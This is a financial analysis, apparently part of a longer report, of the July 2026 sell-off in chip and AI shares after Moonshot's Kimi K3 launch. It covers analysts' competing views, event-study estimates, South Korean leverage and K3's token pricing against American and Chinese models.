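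How much the lead had shrunk also depended on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. O'Brien recounts that in February Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using it to copy Claude's abilities. Beijing calls such claims groundless. If K3 owed its strength to distillation, Moonshot would still need American developers to go first and would struggle to overtake them. Angelopoulos of Arena told The Information that K3 was a sign Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also thought distillation probably could not explain K3's performance. Fung thought the dispute was less important for investors, because a lead that rivals can copy within months gives a company little protection, whatever method they use.

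Moonshot had not disclosed what hardware it used, so nobody who sold Nvidia shares on Friday over the fear about export controls knew whether the company had managed without Nvidia's chips. If Moonshot trained K3 on a large stock of them, the controls had failed to keep them out of its hands, but the chips were as necessary as ever. The fear for Nvidia is better founded if Moonshot used processors from Huawei, its partner.

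American companies could also respond to the threat to their lead by spending more. Fung argued that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had no choice but to improve their models, which would require the latest processors and HBM. On this view, K3 arguably strengthened the case for owning shares in chip makers. Fung compared the situation to the 1970s, when Indian drug companies used a patent loophole to copy American medicines by making them with different processes. The American companies kept innovating and moved into biologics, which are harder to copy.

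The comparison makes the model developers' position look a little better than it is. American drug companies could still rely on patents in their main markets, and the profits paid for research. A model developer whose lead lasts a few weeks or months has much less time to earn back what it spent.

### Why others thought investors had misread K3

Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, shared many of the sellers' fears but drew the opposite conclusion about chips. TechNews' *中國 AI 模型嚇壞華爾街* (2026), published in Taiwan on Monday 20 July, based its headline on his view and added that analysts thought investors had not yet understood the situation.

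Baker wrote on X that K3 was potentially negative for Anthropic and OpenAI but "net positive for essentially every other company in the world". He feared a future in which two or three developers dominate and earn 90% margins on inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. They could use that money to take over the businesses around them, from data centres to software. Baker argued that anything that lowers margins on models is "good for every other AI layer" (quoted in Wing VC's *Kimi*), including power, semiconductors and the hyperscalers. He grouped K3 with models from other developers, and the news site Techmeme listed his post under the heading *Models like Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, and Muse 1.1*, so his argument depends more on competition than on K3 being Chinese or open.

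Suppose customers spend $100 on tokens and the developer's margin is 90%, so it keeps $90 and spends $10 on computing. If competition cuts the margin to 50% and customers still spend $100, the developer spends $50 on computing, five times as much as before. If customers instead use the same number of tokens, their bill falls to $20 and the developer still spends $10 on computing. Suppliers of computing for inference earn at least as much revenue in both cases, while the developer's profit falls from $90 to $50 in the first case and $10 in the second. A 90% margin is high but not absurd. Wing VC, a venture capital firm, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic earns gross margins above 80% on the models it sells to businesses for use in their software.

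Some people on X extended Baker's premise about competition, arguing that lower margins would reduce capex because investors had funded data centres expecting high margins. In *Moonshot's Red Queen*, mtslive describes this argument and raises two objections to Baker's premise, both of which Baker had acknowledged. The first is that K3 is slower than the American models and seems weaker on tasks that need a lot of logical reasoning, which may be the most valuable ones. The second is that OpenAI and Anthropic sell more than access to a model. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 owed much to Claude Code, its programming tool, and both companies were moving into applications.

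The Belgian asset manager DPAM also thought Baker's kind of optimism was premature. DPAM's *Kimi K3 is not the threat you think it is* describes the profit on inference as a tax that customers pay on every token and that funds the training of the next model. If competition removes that profit before businesses finish adopting AI, developers may be unable to afford the better models that would have justified the new data centres. DPAM was still calm about K3 because it thought the model was too expensive to reduce margins much.

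Patrick Moorhead, chief executive of the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy, took a view closer to Baker's. O'Brien reports that Moorhead called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one in 2025, and thought K3 could be good for parts of the AI industry while posing a revenue challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI. NeuronFeed also quotes him as saying "we are far away from super-intelligence", which presumably means that developers still have plenty of reason to buy computing power.

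Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) identifies much the same winners and losers. Running the most capable version of K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia processors costing several million dollars, so Nvidia's shareholders should welcome the excitement about the model, while developers have more to worry about. But Semafor suggests that developers might respond by keeping their best models to themselves and using them to run their own software businesses. K3 would then give the leading developers a reason to try to take over other parts of the economy, which Baker had hoped it would prevent.

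Some fund managers in Asia thought memory makers would do well too. Stanley Tang of Sumitomo Mitsui DS Asset Management said a popular K3 could speed up the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and so was unlikely to reduce demand for memory. Tang was much gloomier about model developers, saying that "some of the models could become worthless", a risk Tang thought the market had yet to consider fully.

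Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, called Friday's selling of the cloud companies Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft "misplaced". He doubted that American businesses, government agencies or companies that work with the government would adopt Chinese open-weight models to save money on inference. The reason given in Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* is that the US government is increasingly unlikely to let these organizations depend on a rival state for such an important technology. Morningstar also doubts that K3 performs as well in real work as in benchmarks.

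Morningstar also argues that the cloud companies would be fine even if its first argument, which relies on a forecast of what Washington will allow, is wrong. A business that moved entirely to open models would still need to rent computers, store data and manage security, and cheaper inference would increase its demand for computing. This reasoning does not extend to OpenAI and Anthropic, which could still suffer if the forecast is wrong.

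Max Weinbach of the research firm Creative Strategies told Ji and Pedone that K3 was a "good model" but that, for the economics of computing, it "doesn't really change anything". Running it well takes racks of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 processors at $4 million to $6 million each, so most companies can't avoid the developers' prices by buying their own hardware. Weinbach also thought that GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, was better and cheaper than K3. If so, OpenAI had no need to cut its prices in response to K3.

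DPAM agreed that K3 was not cheap and needed many chips, and called it the opposite of DeepSeek in almost every structural respect. Operators have to spread K3's 896 experts across many processors, and the traffic between them favours Nvidia's most expensive systems, in which 72 processors work as one. This supports demand for chips that might otherwise seem threatened by K3's design, which reduces the amount of data the model has to keep about the text it is working on. DPAM overstates the contrast by describing DeepSeek's model as small enough to run locally, since 671 billion parameters are far too many for an ordinary computer.

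By late July some analysts had backed away from the comparison with DeepSeek because a model of K3's size needs so much computing, according to Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street*. That is a good response to the fear that Chinese models would need fewer chips, but a weaker one to Malek and Hou, who worried about what American developers could charge. A cloud company can buy the racks, host K3 and sell access by the token to customers, who don't need their own processors.

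### A correction already under way

Other analysts paid little attention to K3's merits. They argued that chip shares had risen unsustainably fast and had already been falling for weeks, and that nervous or indebted holders would have sold on almost any bad news.

Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026) reported on the Sunday after the launch that a large fund of chip shares had lost 20% since its record on 22 June, more than three weeks before K3's launch. John Roque, head of technical analysis at 22V Research, said the shares "got to extremes" and were now in a correction as rash as the rise. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, called the rise "parabolic", meaning that it kept getting steeper, and said such moves tend to have unpredictable, ugly endings. He had seen signs of trouble in May, when Nvidia's shares fell after strong results.

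The pattern of losses gives some support to the profit-taking explanation. Intel had fallen about 33% since 22 June and Micron nearly 30%, but each was still worth more than double its value at the start of the year. Nvidia, which had been a favourite long before those two, had lost close to 3%. Investors who feared a collapse in AI spending would probably have sold Nvidia heavily too, whereas those taking profits would naturally start with the shares that had just risen sharply.

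Fundstrat suggested that borrowed money had made the fall worse. When prices drop, investors who bought shares with loans have to put up more cash (a margin call) and may have to sell quickly to raise it. Those sales push prices down further and set off more margin calls, even if no one has changed their mind about AI. In its technical analysis, Fundstrat treated the week as a rotation, with money moving from one group of shares to another, and noted a record close for a fund that weights all S&P 500 companies equally.

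However, Fundstrat said that K3 had "likely catalyzed" the faster selling on Thursday 16 July, the day of the launch, after several weeks of rotation out of the companies that receive AI capex. It was commenting on crypto-mining companies, many of which had moved into AI data centres. On Fundstrat's account, K3 affected the timing and speed of a fall that was coming anyway. This is harder to refute than the claim that K3 was a mere pretext.

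Doubts about capex could also have caused the correction even if Moonshot had not launched K3. Christopher Wood, head of global equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote earlier in July of "AI fatigue" and of uncertainty about which hyperscalers would profit from their spending. Slok gave his warning in the same weeks. So someone can believe that K3 had little to do with the sell-off and still share the sellers' fear that the data centres will not earn back their cost.

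### Where the views part

The disagreement turns on four questions of fact:

- How much of the fall did K3 cause? Roque and Sosnick need the answer to be "not much", while anyone who reads the losses as the market's judgement on K3 needs it to be a large share.
- Is K3 cheap? The alarm assumes so, and Weinbach and DPAM deny it. The answer depends partly on whether one compares the price of a token or the cost of finishing a task.
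- Do cheaper models reduce the demand for chips? Tirumalai, Baker and Morningstar expect customers to use so much more AI that demand rises. Slok thought that demand might instead level off well below the capacity that companies are building.
- Can K3 take revenue from other developers? Baker, Moorhead and Tang saw a real threat to them, while Khan thought that most American customers would stay away from Chinese models.

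## How much of the fall Kimi K3 caused

Most of the fall in chip shares came too early for K3 to have caused it. If the SOX's level on 22 June, the day of its record, is set to 100, the index closed at about 80 on Friday 17 July. Adding back Thursday's and Friday's losses gives about 85 for Wednesday 15 July, so about three-quarters of the decline happened before launch day.

K3 launched during Thursday's session, so that day's fall can be split only roughly into before and after. Zhang (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* ("Zhipu plunges, and Kimi is only the fuse"), puts the launch in the early hours of 17 July in Beijing, which is no earlier than noon on Thursday in New York. It was no later than 2:33 p.m., the time of Arena's post. If the selling ran at an even pace all day, the SOX lost between 0.8 and 2.3 of those points on Thursday after the launch, and another 1.3 on Friday. Together, these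 losses are 11% to 18% of the fall since June.

This range covers the whole fall during the period when investors could have known about K3, including their responses to other news. Economists have a standard method for trying to remove the effect of that other news.

### The event-study method

An event study compares what a share did when some news came out with what it would normally have done on such a day. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes it as a way to measure what an event did to the value of a firm. The usual version starts from the share's relation to the wider market:

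abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

- The actual return is the percentage change in the share, or in an index such as the SOX, on the day of the news.
- The market return is the percentage change in a broad index on the same day.
- β (beta) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%.
- α (alpha) is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. It is normally tiny.

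Researchers estimate α and β by fitting a straight line to returns from an earlier period, often the 120 or so trading days before the event. The part in brackets is then the predicted return, and the abnormal return is the actual return minus this prediction. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

The result has to be compared with the prediction's usual error. If the line misses by two percentage points on an ordinary day, a one-point miss on the day of the news could easily be chance. Even a large miss only describes how prices moved. *Event Studies*, a chapter of an online textbook on data analysis, says that treating it as the effect of the event takes further assumptions. The main one here is that nothing else important to chip makers happened that day.

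### Applying it to 17 July

On Friday 17 July the Nasdaq 100 fell about 1.5% and the SOX about 1.6%. Suppose that the SOX usually moves 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq 100, and that α is zero. Then

predicted return = 1.5 × (−1.5%) = −2.25%

abnormal return = −1.6% − (−2.25%) = +0.65 percentage points

Chip shares did slightly better than expected given how much the market fell that day, so by this calculation K3 did them no particular damage.

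The β of 1.5 is an assumption, not an estimate from past prices, but the sign of the abnormal return doesn't depend much on it. The return becomes negative only if β is below about 1.07. That would make chip shares hardly more volatile than the Nasdaq 100, and in the summer of 2026 they were much more volatile.

A more serious problem is that K3 may have pulled down the market too. If investors sold technology shares broadly because of K3, the formula treats that part of the fall as normal and subtracts it. In the extreme case, if K3 caused the whole 1.5% fall in the Nasdaq 100, it also caused the full 1.6% fall in chip shares. Netflix's drop that day also helped pull down the Nasdaq 100, so the formula predicts a fall in chip shares partly because of unrelated news about Netflix.

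Friday may also be the wrong event date. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns the news, and advises keeping the window around it as short as possible. For American shares that day is Thursday 16 July, because K3 came out during New York trading hours. The Nasdaq 100 lost about 1.6% that day, judging by its two-day loss. With the same β, the SOX should have lost 2.4%, but it lost 4.3%, an abnormal return of −1.9 percentage points.

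Most of Thursday's session probably took place before the launch, and daily prices cannot show whether the abnormal loss also came before it. Minute-by-minute prices for that afternoon would be more useful than any refinement of β.

### What the published studies found

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the two episodes directly. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, reports plain percentage changes, without subtracting a predicted return:

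| | DeepSeek, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| SOX | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |

The two market-wide falls, which the paper calls remarkably similar, look less so because the figures cover different numbers of trading days. Each figure runs from the close on the first date to the close on the last. Because 25 and 26 January 2025 were a weekend, the DeepSeek column covers one trading day, while the K3 column covers two, and the launch came partway through the first.

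In the table, the Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount in both windows, so chip shares can be compared more fairly. Whatever β is, the market accounts for about the same number of points of the SOX's loss each time, provided that β hadn't changed much. The SOX still fell more than three points further in 2025. With a β of 1.5, its abnormal return is −4.6 points for DeepSeek and about −1.2 for K3. For Nvidia, the abnormal return is −12.5 points for DeepSeek and roughly zero for K3.

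Taboga does not try to isolate K3's effect, because the window also included company results, a wider fall in chip shares and the renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga adds that the effect could have been larger than the falls, because good news in the same days, such as TSMC's profits, may have offset part of it.

Event studies have measured DeepSeek's effect on share prices. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, studied the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025, predicting each share's return from the market, the relative performance of small and large companies, and that of cheap and expensive shares. Over those days, American AI developers and their hardware suppliers returned 4.6 percentage points less than predicted. Companies that could use AI did better, as judged by how often their managers mentioned generative AI on calls with investors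 in 2023 and 2024. The 733 companies in the upper half by this measure gained about 1.2% relative to the rest, worth some $200 billion. The same test found no significant effect in the six days before the release, which makes it less likely that those companies were already rising relative to the rest.

*Silicon Disruption* (2025), a conference paper, also found a significant negative reaction to DeepSeek among American semiconductor shares.

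Zhao's window ended when public interest in DeepSeek peaked, eight days after the release. A window that long for K3 would leave almost no fall to explain, because by the close on Tuesday 21 July the SOX had recovered nearly everything it had lost since the day before the launch. An analyst could therefore find a large K3 effect or none by choosing whether to end the window on Friday or Tuesday.

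Studies of many releases avoid depending on a single date, but they don't help much here. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight. American technology shares closely tied to AI may have done worse around the open-weight releases, but the results were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, identified companies whose shares tend to rise when people use more AI. Around releases from the leading developers, these shares beat those of the least exposed companies by 1.7% over five days. A strong new model is therefore often good news for shares linked to AI, at least when it comes from a developer that investors already regarded as a leader.

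### What else was pushing shares down

Korean shares had been falling hard, on and off, for six weeks. These are closing moves in per cent, with a cell left empty where there is no figure:

| | KOSPI | Samsung Electronics | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | −5.54 | | |
| 8 June | −8.29 | | |
| 23 June | −9.99 | −12.31 | −12.47 |
| 7 July | | −6.9 | −6 |
| 13 July | −8.95 | −10.70 | −15.37 |

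The KOSPI set its record of 9,114.55 on 22 June, according to The Korea Times (2026). By 20 July it had lost about 2,600 points, and 88% of that loss came before anyone in Seoul could trade on the news of K3's launch.

The explanations for these falls changed from week to week. The Korea Times' *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (2026) reported that investors in early June worried that the boom in chip earnings was ending and that interest rates would rise. On 7 July Samsung's shares fell 6.9% even though the company announced a 19-fold rise in quarterly operating profit. The selling spread to Europe, where the chip-equipment maker ASML dropped more than 5%. *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (Stonor, 2026) reported that Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, told clients that expectations had begun "to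 outrun fundamentals".

The fall on 13 July came just after SK Hynix's successful stock-market debut in the United States. The rout in chip shares overshadowed that debut, according to *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off* (Lee, 2026). The fall triggered the KOSPI's seventh circuit breaker of the year, which halts trading for 20 minutes when the index stays more than 8% down for a minute.

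In the two days before the launch, the bad news was mostly about memory chips and data centres. On Wednesday 15 July, Micron fell 8.0% in New York and Western Digital fell 8.8%. *더 간다더니 또 뒤통수"⋯반도체 쇼크에 코스피·코스닥 급락, 개미들 '울상'* (설, 2026) quotes a Korean analyst who linked the selling to fear that memory prices had peaked. Supply looked likely to grow, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT had begun taking orders for an $8.55 billion share sale. Demand looked less certain. Lee reports that Morgan Stanley saw data-centre cancellations and delays becoming more widespread, and pointed to a postponed development in Wyoming and a one-year moratorium on new data centres in New York.

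Interest rates had less influence on the day itself. On 16 July the Bank of Korea raised its rate from 2.50% to 2.75%, the first increase in three and a half years. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop over 6 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026) lists this among the causes of that day's fall, while Lee says it had little effect because investors had expected it. Lee's account is easier to believe, because an unexpected increase would have hurt most companies, yet Samsung Biologics, Hanwha Aerospace and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries all rose.

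The Next Web blamed much of Friday's losses on disappointing results from Netflix and TSMC. Netflix's results did disappoint, but they don't explain the fall in chip stocks. TSMC's results were good, and its shares more likely fell because investors had already paid for good results and wanted better ones. Samsung's shares had also fallen after good results ten days earlier. The war with Iran was certainly a separate shock. Oil prices rose on Friday and again on Monday, which is bad for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because they import nearly all of their oil.

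Doubts about how companies would pay for AI are the hardest cause to separate from K3, because K3 could have strengthened them. In *'A lot of panic around the AI investment'* (Roytburg, 2026), Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo argued that if investors feared poor returns would force the hyperscalers to cut capex, shares in hyperscalers and chip makers should fall together. For months the two groups had often moved in opposite directions, because investors were buying chip makers and selling the hyperscalers that paid them. Their correlation in July was −31%, the lowest on record.

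On Friday 17 July, Alphabet and Meta both fell by more than the SOX. This is some evidence that investors were worried about the return on data centres that day. K3 is an obvious reason for that worry, but not the only one. The cost of AI alone could evidently alarm investors, since Alphabet had its worst day of the year the following week, after raising its planned capex for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, compared with $91 billion in 2025.

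### The collapse of Z.ai and MiniMax

The best evidence that K3 moved share prices comes from Hong Kong. On Friday, Z.ai fell 28.5% to HK$1,107 and MiniMax fell 15.6% to HK$216, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Both companies sell access to models like Moonshot's and have few other businesses.

Large falls were not rare for Z.ai or MiniMax. Both were down more than 10% during trading on 26 June, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股震荡下挫，智谱、MINIMAX-W均跌超10%* (2026). On 13 July, three days before the launch, MiniMax fell almost 19% at one point to its lowest price since listing, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax一度跌近19%* (2026). Z.ai had also risen by as much as 40% in a single day in June.

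A rough version of the event-study formula helps separate K3's effect from the wider market's fall. The Shanghai market fell 3% on 17 July. If Z.ai and MiniMax both move three times as much as that market, which is a generous assumption, the market accounts for 9 percentage points of each fall. That leaves about 19 points for Z.ai and fewer than 7 for MiniMax. Z.ai's 19 points are hard to dismiss as evidence of a K3 effect. MiniMax's fall is much weaker evidence, because its shares had fallen more on an earlier day that week, without K3.

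Investors also had a clear reason to single out Z.ai. Its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it. Zhang points out that both models can take in a million tokens and are aimed at the same customers, who want long programming jobs done on large codebases. Goldman Sachs analysts thought the falls reflected concern about prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*.

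The larger Chinese technology companies' shares hardly moved, so a general sell-off of Chinese AI stocks is unlikely. Over Taboga's window, Alibaba lost 0.7% and Tencent 1.3%, while Xiaomi gained 3.9%. Taboga attributes this to the companies having other products, customers and infrastructure through which to earn money from AI. Another explanation is that Alibaba and Tencent are among Moonshot's backers, so they stood to benefit from K3's success.

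K3 cannot explain all of the loss even at Z.ai, unless word of the model leaked before the launch. Taboga puts Z.ai's loss at 35.1%, measured from Wednesday's close. The shares fell 28.49% on Friday, so they must have fallen about 9% on Thursday, when Hong Kong stopped trading at least eight hours before the launch.

According to Zhang, Z.ai was already vulnerable. It had raised about HK$4.9 billion when it listed in January and had spent all but HK$308 million of it by the end of June. In a sale completed on Monday 13 July, it raised another HK$31 billion by selling new shares at HK$1,588 each, and it expected to use up that money by the end of 2027. By Thursday's close the price was around HK$1,548, so the buyers were losing money before K3 was released. Investors had been willing to finance Z.ai's losses because its revenue was growing quickly and because very few model developers were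 publicly traded. K3 put that growth in doubt, and a listing by Moonshot would make such shares less scarce.

The timing of the falls in Asia is weaker evidence that K3 hurt chip makers' shares, because Friday's sessions there also followed overnight losses in New York. Tokyo had also fallen on Thursday, before the launch, after American chip shares fell overnight. If K3 caused the difference between the two days' falls, it lowered the Nikkei by about one percentage point. K3 probably contributed to Taiwan's larger fall too, but nobody can say how much.

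### Why South Korea amplified the shock

South Korea's KOSPI index would have swung widely that summer on almost any news about AI, because Samsung and SK Hynix made up half of it. A 10% fall in both takes 5% off the index if other shares don't move. The true concentration was higher, because other large companies on the exchange own stakes in these two. SK Square, which holds a large stake in SK Hynix, fell 12.3% on 16 July.

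Many owners of the two shares had bought them with borrowed money, directly or through a fund. Individual investors put about 78 trillion won ($54 billion) into KOSPI shares in May and June, according to *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026). In late May the government allowed single-stock leveraged funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily return of one company's shares. Many investors later blamed these funds for the market's swings, and in mid-July the authorities stopped new ones from listing.

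The funds have to sell after a fall because they promise a fixed multiple every day. Take a fund that promises twice the daily return of SK Hynix and holds 100 billion won of its investors' money. It borrows another 100 billion and buys shares worth 200 billion. Then the share price falls 10%:

| Billion won | Before | After the fall | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 200 | 180 | 160 |
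| Debt | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Investors' money | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Shares ÷ investors' money | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |

The investors have lost 20%, as promised. But the fund now holds 2.25 times their money in shares, so it must sell 20 billion won's worth to get back to two. In general a fund that promises a multiple L has to trade

L × (L − 1) × investors' money × percentage change in the share

which for a fund with a multiple of two is twice the investors' money times the fall. It trades in the same direction as the market and pays no attention to the reason for the move. After a 10% rise the fund would have to buy 20 billion won of shares, so these funds also make rallies steeper.

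By this formula, a fund of 100 billion won had to sell about 23 billion won of SK Hynix shares after the 11.5% fall on 16 July, but only about 8.5 billion after the 4.2% fall on the 20th. The forced selling was therefore heavier on the 16th, before K3's launch, than on the 20th, after it. Funds usually rebalance towards the end of the session, but on the 20th both Samsung and SK Hynix closed slightly above their early-afternoon prices. If the funds' selling added to the losses that day, other investors' buying more than offset it.

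Margin loans to share buyers were at a record high, according to Financial News. These loans force sales more slowly than the funds do, because a borrower can keep the shares through small losses and must add cash only when their value falls too low relative to the loan. Suppose an investor bought 100 million won of SK Hynix shares at the close on Friday 10 July, using 60 million won borrowed from a broker that requires the shares to be worth at least 1.4 times the loan. The broker would demand more cash if the shares fell by more than 16%, to below 84 million won.

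SK Hynix closed 15.4% below that purchase price on 13 July and, after a brief recovery, 15.5% below it on 16 July, which left this investor just within the broker's limit. On Monday 20 July the share fell another 4.2%, taking the loss to 19%, and the broker could then demand cash or sell the shares. The same fall two weeks earlier would not have forced anyone in this position to sell. If K3 caused even part of Monday's fall, it had a larger effect in Seoul than the news itself warranted, because the earlier losses had left so many borrowers close to the limit.

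## Kimi K3's price against Chinese and American models

K3 cost about a third as much to use as Claude Fable 5, nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and many times more than DeepSeek's models. On launch day Axios wrote that K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost", which was true of the price compared with Fable 5 but not with Sol. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, called K3 the most expensive model a Chinese lab had released.

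### List prices

Developers charge different rates for three kinds of token. New input is text the model has to process from scratch. Cached input is text it processed in a recent request, which costs much less to reuse because the developer has stored the intermediate results. Output is everything the model writes, including the reasoning it does before it answers. These were the prices in July 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

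| | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | | | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 4.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |

Most of these prices come from The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. The output prices for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 are from Gordon, and GLM-5.2's input price is from the price tracker LLMBase.

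K3's prices are identical to those of Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model, and exactly 30% of Fable 5's. K3 is more expensive than other Chinese models. Its output costs 3.4 times as much as GLM-5.2's and 17 times as much as DeepSeek V4's. Moonshot also charges nearly four times as much for K3's output as it did for K2.6's.

K3 was still more expensive than other open-weight models in its class in November. DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from a company that runs open models for customers, lists median prices for that class of $0.43 for input and $1.84 for output. K3 cost about seven times as much for input and about eight times as much for output.

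### The blended price

A blended price combines the three rates into one, using an assumed mix of tokens. Artificial Analysis assumes that 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. For K3 this gives

0.7 × $0.30 + 0.2 × $3.00 + 0.1 × $15.00 = $0.21 + $0.60 + $1.50 = $2.31

On the Monday after the launch, The Standard reported a "hybrid" price of $2.3 for K3, a record for a Chinese model, compared with $1.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $0.9 for GLM-5.2. The Standard does not name a source for the prices or the mix behind them, and credits Goldman Sachs only with the comments that come just after the figures.

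The mix was almost certainly the one Artificial Analysis uses, since it reproduces the figure for K3. It also fits the figure for GLM-5.2 if cached input is priced at about $0.26 per million tokens, which is plausible. New input and output contribute $0.28 and $0.44, and cached input would add the remaining $0.18 or so. A simpler mix of three parts new input to one part output, with no caching, would have put K3 at $6.00.

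The blended price depends on the assumed mix of tokens. Output makes up a tenth of the tokens but nearly two-thirds of K3's $2.31, so a customer who generates a smaller share of output will pay a lower blended price. Moonshot AI reported in its launch post that more than 90% of input in coding work came from the cache, compared with 78% in the standard mix. At 90%, with the same share of output, the blended price drops to about $2.01.

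### The cost of a finished task

Price per token is a poor guide to the final bill, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. When Willison asked K3 to write code for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, it used 16,658 output tokens, 13,241 of them on reasoning, and the drawing cost 25 cents. K3's only reasoning effort setting at launch was the maximum.

Developers also divide text into tokens differently. *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a comparison by the billing software company Solvimon, estimates that Claude models since Opus 4.7 produce about 30% more tokens for the same text. Fable 5 is therefore more expensive than its list price suggests.

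Artificial Analysis avoids both problems by measuring each model's average cost per task across the tests in its index. The cost figures below are from Artificial Analysis (2026), except those for Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Bloomberg took from the same firm. The blended prices are list prices weighted by the standard mix, except GLM-5.2's, which is The Standard's figure.

| | Blended price per million tokens | Cost per task |
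|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $7.70 | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.35 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $2.31 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.90 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | | $0.02 |

K3's tokens cost a little over half as much as Sol's, but its tasks cost 90% as much. If the two models used a similar mix of tokens, K3 must have used between 1.5 and 1.8 times as many tokens per task as Sol.

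K3 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the index at about half the cost, but OpenAI was already selling a slightly better model than K3 for ten cents more per task. This weakens the first step of the sellers' argument, that K3 did nearly the same work as the best American models at a lower price. Anyone worried about very cheap models had more reason to worry about DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which cost 4 cents a task and scored 44 on the index to K3's 57.

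K3 used about 132 million output tokens to complete the index, 21% fewer than Moonshot's earlier K2.6. At list prices, though, its output cost about $1,980, up from about $660 for K2.6, because each token cost much more.

On longer jobs, K3 could cost more than an American model. On 21 July, Artificial Analysis published results from AA-Briefcase, a test in which models work through thousands of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. K3 ranked second in quality, behind Fable 5. It cost $10.57 per task, about ten times as much as K2.6 and more than Opus 4.8, and took nearly an hour on average.

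Input accounted for most of K3's cost per task. K3 generated about 120,000 tokens per task, which cost $1.80 at list price, so the other $8.77 or so must have been for input. It took an average of 83 turns to finish, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol. Each turn usually resends the conversation so far, so input costs build up even at the cached rate. K3's output price, half of Sol's, was therefore a poor guide to the cost of this kind of work.

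### What outside hosts charged

Once Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, other companies could run the model and compete with Moonshot on price. Willison (2026), in *111 posts tagged "ai-in-china"*, found seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter that day, but most charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot.

By 17 November, nearly four months later, the price had barely changed. DeepInfra's guide lists nine providers that Artificial Analysis was tracking that day. Eight of them, including Moonshot, Amazon and Databricks, charged identical prices for all three kinds of token. The ninth, Makora, charged $1 for new input but $0.50 for cached input, for a blended price of $2.05. DeepInfra itself charged 5% less than Moonshot.

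Some hosts offered larger discounts. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, which compared a wider group of hosts that autumn, listed Makora at $1.72 and LithosAI at $1.85. Customers who could wait also paid less. Doubleword charged half the normal input price for work it could return within 24 hours, and Moonshot took 40% off similar batches, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*.

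Hosts selling an identical model would normally undercut each other until the price approached the cost of running it. Perhaps $3 and $15 were already close to that cost. Another possible explanation is K3's licence, which requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot. If those agreements include a fee per token or a minimum price, the hosts had little room to lower their prices.

### Why K3 cost more than other Chinese models

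Moonshot's launch post describes K3's token price as "highly competitive" for a model of its size but does not explain why it is higher than K2.6's. The increase has four plausible explanations, with different implications for the price war that stock sellers feared.

#### Confidence in the model's quality

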